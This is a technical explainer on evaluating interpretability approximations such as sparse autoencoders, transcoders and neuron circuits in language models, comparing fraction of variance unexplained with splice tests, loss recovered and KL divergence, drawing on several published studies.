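Learning correct features doesn't guarantee a low FVU either. Chanin used artificial activations with 16,384 true features and SAEs that could learn only 4,096 features. An SAE that reproduced the 4,096 most common features exactly would leave all the variance from the other 12,288 unexplained. An SAE that blended several rare features into one might have a lower FVU, even though its features would be wrong.

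### How many neurons it takes

Using neurons as features requires no learned dictionary. A classic MLP is in effect a transcoder whose features are its neurons, with an FVU of 0 because it reproduces its own output exactly. The disadvantage is that a description of its output has to include thousands of neurons, so the main question is how many of them a person can leave out.

One way to put neurons on the same plot as a transcoder is to keep the k neurons that contribute most to the MLP's output on each token, set the others to their average activations, and compute the FVU of the output. With k = 0 the FVU is 1, and with every neuron it is 0. (Setting the other neurons to zero instead can push the FVU above 1, as Shabalin and Piotrowski's result shows.)

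Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, counted the units needed for a task instead. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb should agree with "athlete" and not with "managers". For each kind of unit, they estimated how much every unit contributed to the choice between the singular and plural verb, kept the top ones as a circuit, and set the rest to their averages. They measured the result by

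faithfulness = (score of circuit − score with nothing kept) / (score of full model − score with nothing kept)

where the score is how strongly the model prefers the correct verb. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. They also did the reverse, removing the circuit and keeping everything else, which should bring the same ratio down to 0.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, and neuron circuits were as small and faithful as circuits made of SAE features. Earlier researchers had judged neurons less favourably, partly because they used the individual numbers in the MLP's output vector, which mix the contributions of all the neurons. Circuits made from these numbers had to be about 100 times larger than circuits made from the activations inside the MLP.

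The result also depends on the method for picking units. With an older method, integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the SAE circuits. The gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones when estimating contributions. They ran the final tests on the original model, so the linear approximation affected only which neurons they chose. Experiments with Gemma 2 and the Gemma Scope SAEs supported this conclusion.

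On ordinary text, these 200 neurons would still have a high FVU, because fixing all the other neurons at their averages would leave most of the variance in the MLPs' outputs unexplained. A circuit for verb agreement can leave out everything the model represents about athletes or managers, as long as the right verb still scores higher than the wrong one. The experiment shows that a small set of neurons can explain one narrow behaviour, but SAEs and transcoders might still need fewer units to describe everything in an activation vector.

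If anything, the comparison favored the SAEs, because an SAE circuit could include the SAE's error vector as a single unit. That unit holds all the variance the SAE fails to explain, and nobody can interpret it as they would a feature. Neuron circuits have no such unit. However, a neuron that responds to several unrelated things takes more effort to understand than a feature with a single meaning, so two circuits with the same number of units are not necessarily equally easy to interpret.

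## Testing whether the unexplained part matters to the model

An approximation can explain 99.5% of the variance in a layer's activations and still fail to explain half the variance of a quantity the next layer computes from them. This can happen because FVU gives errors of the same size equal weight in every direction, while later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others.

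### Two directions

Suppose activations vary along two uncorrelated directions, with variances of 99 and 1. An approximation reproduces the first direction exactly but has a mean squared error of 0.5 in the second. Its FVU is 0.5/100 = 0.005. But if a later neuron depends only on the second direction, half the variance of its input is unexplained.

More generally, suppose a later neuron multiplies the two directions by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. If the approximation has mean squared errors e₁ and e₂, uncorrelated with each other, and the variances are v₁ and v₂, then

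unexplained fraction of the neuron's input = (w₁²e₁ + w₂²e₂) / (w₁²v₁ + w₂²v₂)

| Weight on first direction | Weight on second direction | Fraction unexplained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

FVU gives the right answer only when the two weights are equally large. It can also greatly overstate how much the approximation's error matters. If the approximation had a mean squared error of 50 in the first direction and none in the second, its FVU would be 0.5, but a neuron that depends only on the second direction would receive exactly the right input.

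In GPT-2 small, variation along the highest-variance direction before layer 10 has little effect on the model's predictions. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. At every position after the first, they replaced the activation's component along that direction with the component from another text. The KL divergence between the model's original and new predictions was only 0.01, smaller than for any of the next 29 principal components. An ordinary SAE still reproduces this direction faithfully.

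### The splice test

A splice test measures the effect of an approximation's errors on the model's predictions. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on held-out text and record its loss, which is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token.
2. Run the same text again, but replace the activations at one layer with the approximation's output and let the later layers continue from there.
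3. Run the text a third time with the activations ablated, which usually means setting them to zero.

The usual score is

loss recovered = (ablated loss − spliced loss) / (ablated loss − original loss)

A score of 1 means that the approximation did not change the loss, and 0 means that it was no better than ablation.

For example, the layer 12 Gemma Scope SAE discussed earlier explains 75% of the variance and raises the loss of Gemma 2 2B from 2.94 to 3.05. According to Neuronpedia, the loss is 12.44 when the activations are ablated. The loss recovered is therefore (12.44 − 3.05) / (12.44 − 2.94), or about 99%.

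The ablation baseline makes it easy to score well, so this result is less impressive than it sounds next to an explained variance of 75%. Giving equal probability to all of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma 2's vocabulary would produce a loss of 12.45, so the ablated model does about as well as random guessing. An SAE that raised the loss from 2.94 to 3.89 would cut the typical probability of the correct token by about 60% and still recover 90% of the loss.

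Researchers should therefore also report the raw increase, which is 0.11 here. This means the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls by about 10%.

In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, an SAE with 16 million features recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss relative to zero ablation, but the resulting loss was that expected from a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. The paper recommends this comparison with training compute as a more natural measure, but it is harder to calculate because it requires knowing how loss falls with compute in similar models.

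Replacing the activations with their mean usually disrupts the model less than replacing them with zero. The mean baseline also matches FVU, since an approximation that always predicts the mean has an FVU of 1 and, under this baseline, a loss recovered of 0. *Causal scrubbing*, which describes a method for testing explanations of neural networks, uses a third baseline, the loss after shuffling the correct answers across outputs. It warns that the percentage of loss recovered isn't very meaningful as a fraction and mainly helps with comparing losses.

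The percentage also depends on where the SAE is in the model. If ablating one attention layer raised the loss by only 0.2, an SAE that raised it by 0.11 would have a loss recovered of 45%, compared with 99% for the same increase in the Gemma example.

### Loss or KL divergence

Loss depends only on the probability of the correct token. If the SAE leaves that probability unchanged but changes the others, the loss recovered is 100%. Loss can also improve when the approximation is wrong, as it did with the formula for modular addition. KL divergence compares the probabilities of all tokens and can't be negative, so it detects both problems. For the Gemma SAE, the KL divergence is 0.10, compared with 10.06 under ablation.

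But *Causal scrubbing* prefers the average loss, because part of a model's behaviour may be noise that isn't worth explaining, and matching the full distribution would require explaining it too. I would report both the average loss and the KL divergence, since they come from the same runs, and rely on the KL divergence to support a claim that the approximation preserves the model's behaviour.

### How closely FVU tracks the loss

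FVU often predicts the increase in loss well when comparing similar SAEs. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* found that, at a fixed L0, the increase in loss followed a simple power law in the squared error as the SAEs became wider. But at the same squared error, TopK SAEs raised the loss less than other designs did, so the relationship doesn't hold across designs.

The relationship between R² and the splice test may not carry over between models either. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a researcher's log, describes SAEs in the middle layers of models of different sizes. At a fixed sparsity, R² was inflated in the larger models because their activations varied more, while the splice test results got worse.

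### Random errors of the same size

In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Gurnee (2024) tested whether an SAE's errors matter more to the model than other errors of the same size. The test used SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small and 2 million tokens. For each activation vector, Gurnee measured the distance to the SAE's reconstruction and chose a random vector at the same distance from the activation. The two substitutes have the same squared error and therefore the same FVU.

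The SAE's reconstructions changed the model's predictions much more than the random vectors did. The KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high, depending on the layer, and the loss increased about 2 to 4 times as much. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the KL ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

Gurnee ruled out two simple explanations. Shrinkage wasn't the cause, because giving the true vector the reconstruction's length had almost no effect on the predictions. Compounding errors across successive tokens didn't fully explain the gap either, because it remained when Gurnee replaced the activation on a single token. However, many reconstructions did only about as much damage as a random vector, while others did far more.

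One hypothesis was that random vectors are too easy a baseline. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions but vary in only 500, and the other 500 don't affect the model's output. About half the squared length of a random error falls in the dimensions that have no effect, while an SAE's error falls mostly in the ones that do. If KL divergence grows with the square of the error in the dimensions that affect the output, this alone would make the SAE's error about twice as damaging as a random error of the same length.

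Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, compared SAE errors with a more realistic random baseline. They generated pairs of random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and used the difference between the vectors in each pair as the error direction. They reproduced Gurnee's result for ordinary random errors, but errors in these more realistic directions generally produced a KL divergence closer to that of the SAE's errors. The remaining gap varied considerably between layers and was close to zero at layer 6.

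So most of the gap seems to come from the shape of the activations, and SAE errors aren't unusually harmful compared with other errors in directions where activations normally vary. But Gurnee's practical point still holds. Adding random noise until FVU reaches 0.1 would be a poor way to estimate the damage from an SAE with an FVU of 0.1, because the noise would probably do much less damage.

A commenter on Gurnee's post saw the result as tentative evidence in favor of SAEs. The commenter reasoned that if small changes spread over many features don't affect the model but larger changes in a few do, errors along true feature directions should be the most damaging. Gurnee replied that this would make the SAE's errors consistently worse than random ones, which doesn't fit the large variation between tokens.

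Lee and Heimersheim also found that as they moved an activation further in a given direction, KL divergence typically stayed low at first and then rose roughly linearly. The damage therefore isn't proportional to the squared error, and halving an SAE's FVU could reduce the damage by much more or much less than half.

### Training on the model's output

If the effect on the output is what matters, SAEs can be trained to minimise it, as Braun and colleagues did with end-to-end SAEs. During training, they kept GPT-2 small fixed, passed the SAE's output through the rest of the model, and minimised the sum of a sparsity penalty and the KL divergence from the original predictions. A second version, which I'll call the downstream version, also penalised squared error in the activations of later layers.

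They compared three SAEs at layer 6 with similar increases in loss:

| Training | L0 | Features in use | Increase in loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error at layer 6 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Downstream version | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAE needed fewer than half as many active features as the ordinary one. At the same L0, both new kinds of SAE raised the loss by less than 45% of the amount that ordinary SAEs did.

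However, the end-to-end SAEs explained much less variance. The end-to-end SAE looks as good as the ordinary one in a splice test, but after the first token its reconstructions had on average only 31% of the true vectors' length, compared with 92% for the ordinary SAE. Even if these reconstructions pointed in the right direction, the squared error would be about 0.69² = 48% of the squared length. The variance can't exceed the mean squared length, so the FVU on these tokens was probably at least 0.48.

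GPT-2 tolerates this partly because each layer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before using it. Braun and colleagues found that rescaling the vectors before comparing them greatly improved the end-to-end SAEs' explained variance, but it was still lower than the ordinary SAE's. Both new kinds of SAE also reproduced the direction of the activations less accurately.

The larger concern is that the model might reach the same predictions through different computations. With the end-to-end SAE, activations in later layers were much further from their original values. Two end-to-end SAEs trained from different random starts also learned very different features, which suggests that many sets of features can produce the same output. The downstream version largely solved both problems. Its errors in later layers were very similar to the ordinary SAE's, and its features were similar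 across random starts.

*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) describes a way to get most of the benefit of end-to-end training with less compute. Karvonen trained SAEs on squared error, then switched to a mixture of squared error and KL divergence for the last 25 million tokens. This removed 20 to 50% of the increase in loss. Using KL divergence alone in that last phase gave virtually the same loss but significantly worse squared error.

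Very small changes to the SAE captured more than half of the improvement, and different kinds of adjustment gave similar gains that were not additive. Karvonen concludes that much of the damage from ordinary SAEs has a common source that is easy to correct. SAEs trained end-to-end from the start had a similar loss but did notably worse on several SAEBench measures, including feature absorption and RAVEL. A good result on the splice test therefore doesn't guarantee good features, just as a low FVU doesn't.

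### Single neurons

A single neuron has only one direction, but some inputs can matter more than others. Squared error gives the most weight to inputs on which the activation is far from its mean. For many neurons, these are mainly the inputs that activate them most strongly. Oikarinen and Weng measured how much of a neuron's effect on the network comes from those inputs.

They set each neuron of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to zero in turn and recorded how much accuracy and loss changed on each test image. They then sorted the images by the neuron's activation. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the share of the variance that the same images would contribute if the neuron's activations followed an exponential distribution, in which stronger activations are progressively rarer.

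| Images with the highest activations | Share of the neuron's effect | Share of variance, exponential distribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 0.03% | 0.26% | 2.0% |
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% | 7.9% |
| Top 2% | 10% | 33% |
| Top 10% | 31% | 63% |
| Top 50% | 77% | 74% |

The top 10% of images would contribute 63% of the variance of such a neuron but account for only 31% of the average neuron's effect. An approximation could therefore get a fairly low FVU by predicting the strong activations well while missing the weaker ones that account for most of the effect. These figures come from an image classifier whose neurons average over the whole image. In a language model, a neuron that is inactive on nearly every token would probably have a more concentrated effect.

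Oikarinen and Weng also ran a splice test on individual neurons. They replaced a neuron's activations with the predictions from a written explanation, after fitting a scale and an offset on separate images, and computed

score = 1 − Σ |loss with prediction − original loss| / Σ |loss with mean − original loss|

where each sum is over images. The absolute values prevent an improvement on one image from cancelling damage on another. Dividing by the effect of the mean is important because replacing one neuron among thousands barely changes the loss, however bad the prediction is.

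The best method, Linear Explanations, had an average score of only 0.073, and the earlier methods averaged at most 0.022. These low scores are about what the correlations would predict. If small errors in the neuron change the loss proportionally, the score should be roughly 1 − √FVU, because it uses absolute rather than squared errors. With recalibrated predictions, FVU is 1 − r², so the expected score is 1 − √(1 − r²). The average correlation for Linear Explanations was 0.377, which gives 0.074. A version that used only labelled concepts had a correlation of 0.292, which gives 0.044, and it scored 0.043.

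For these explanations, the splice test therefore adds little information beyond the correlation. The scale is also demanding, since a score of 0.5 would require an FVU of about 0.25.

### Passing for the wrong reason

A splice test can also be too lenient, because other parts of the network may compensate for a bad approximation. *Causal scrubbing* describes a model with three modules. The model normally uses the first two, but the second was sometimes switched off during training, so the model learned to use the third as a backup whenever the second outputs zero. If the second module's average output is zero, an approximation that always predicts zero has an FVU of 1, yet it passes the splice test because the third module takes over.

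Replacing the second module's output with its output on a randomly chosen input keeps the backup off, because the module no longer looks silent. The wrong information then makes the predictions worse.

*Causal scrubbing* suggests a similar test for approximations. It treats the true activation as the approximation's prediction plus a residual. An ordinary splice test sets the residual to zero. The alternative is to keep the prediction for the current input and add the residual from another input, B:

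substitute = prediction for the current input + (true activation on B − prediction for B)

Swapping the residual should raise the loss if the approximation has missed something important, because the model then receives misleading information about it. The loss should change little if the residual contains nothing the model uses.

Tests that remove a single feature can overstate its importance. Delisle and Tan found that the features that jointly rebuild PC1 also have parts in other directions, which normally cancel. Removing one feature disrupts this cancellation and makes the feature look very important. In four models, removing only the part outside PC1 from each of the 50 most important features caused 88 to 100% of the damage of removing the whole feature.

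Approximations that each pass at a single layer may still fail when used together. Karvonen cites an attempt to replace all of a model's MLP layers with transcoders. The resulting model matched the original's output only about half the time, even on relatively simple behaviours.

### Choosing a test

FVU is the right measure for a claim about activations, such as how much of a neuron's variation a formula predicts. For a claim that an approximation can replace part of the model, researchers should report the raw increase in loss and the KL divergence, both measured on the kind of text the claim is about. Loss recovered is also useful if they state the baseline.

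If FVU is low but the loss rises a lot, the approximation is probably missing low-variance directions that later layers depend on. Measuring the error in later layers can help locate the problem, and briefly training on KL divergence may fix it.

A high FVU with almost no increase in loss is harder to interpret, because the model may not use the missing variance, may compensate for its absence, or may reach the same answer by a different route. Swapping residuals between inputs tests the first explanation, and comparing activations in later layers with their original values helps test the third. Without both tests, the result shows only that the model can predict the tested text about as well with the approximation in place.
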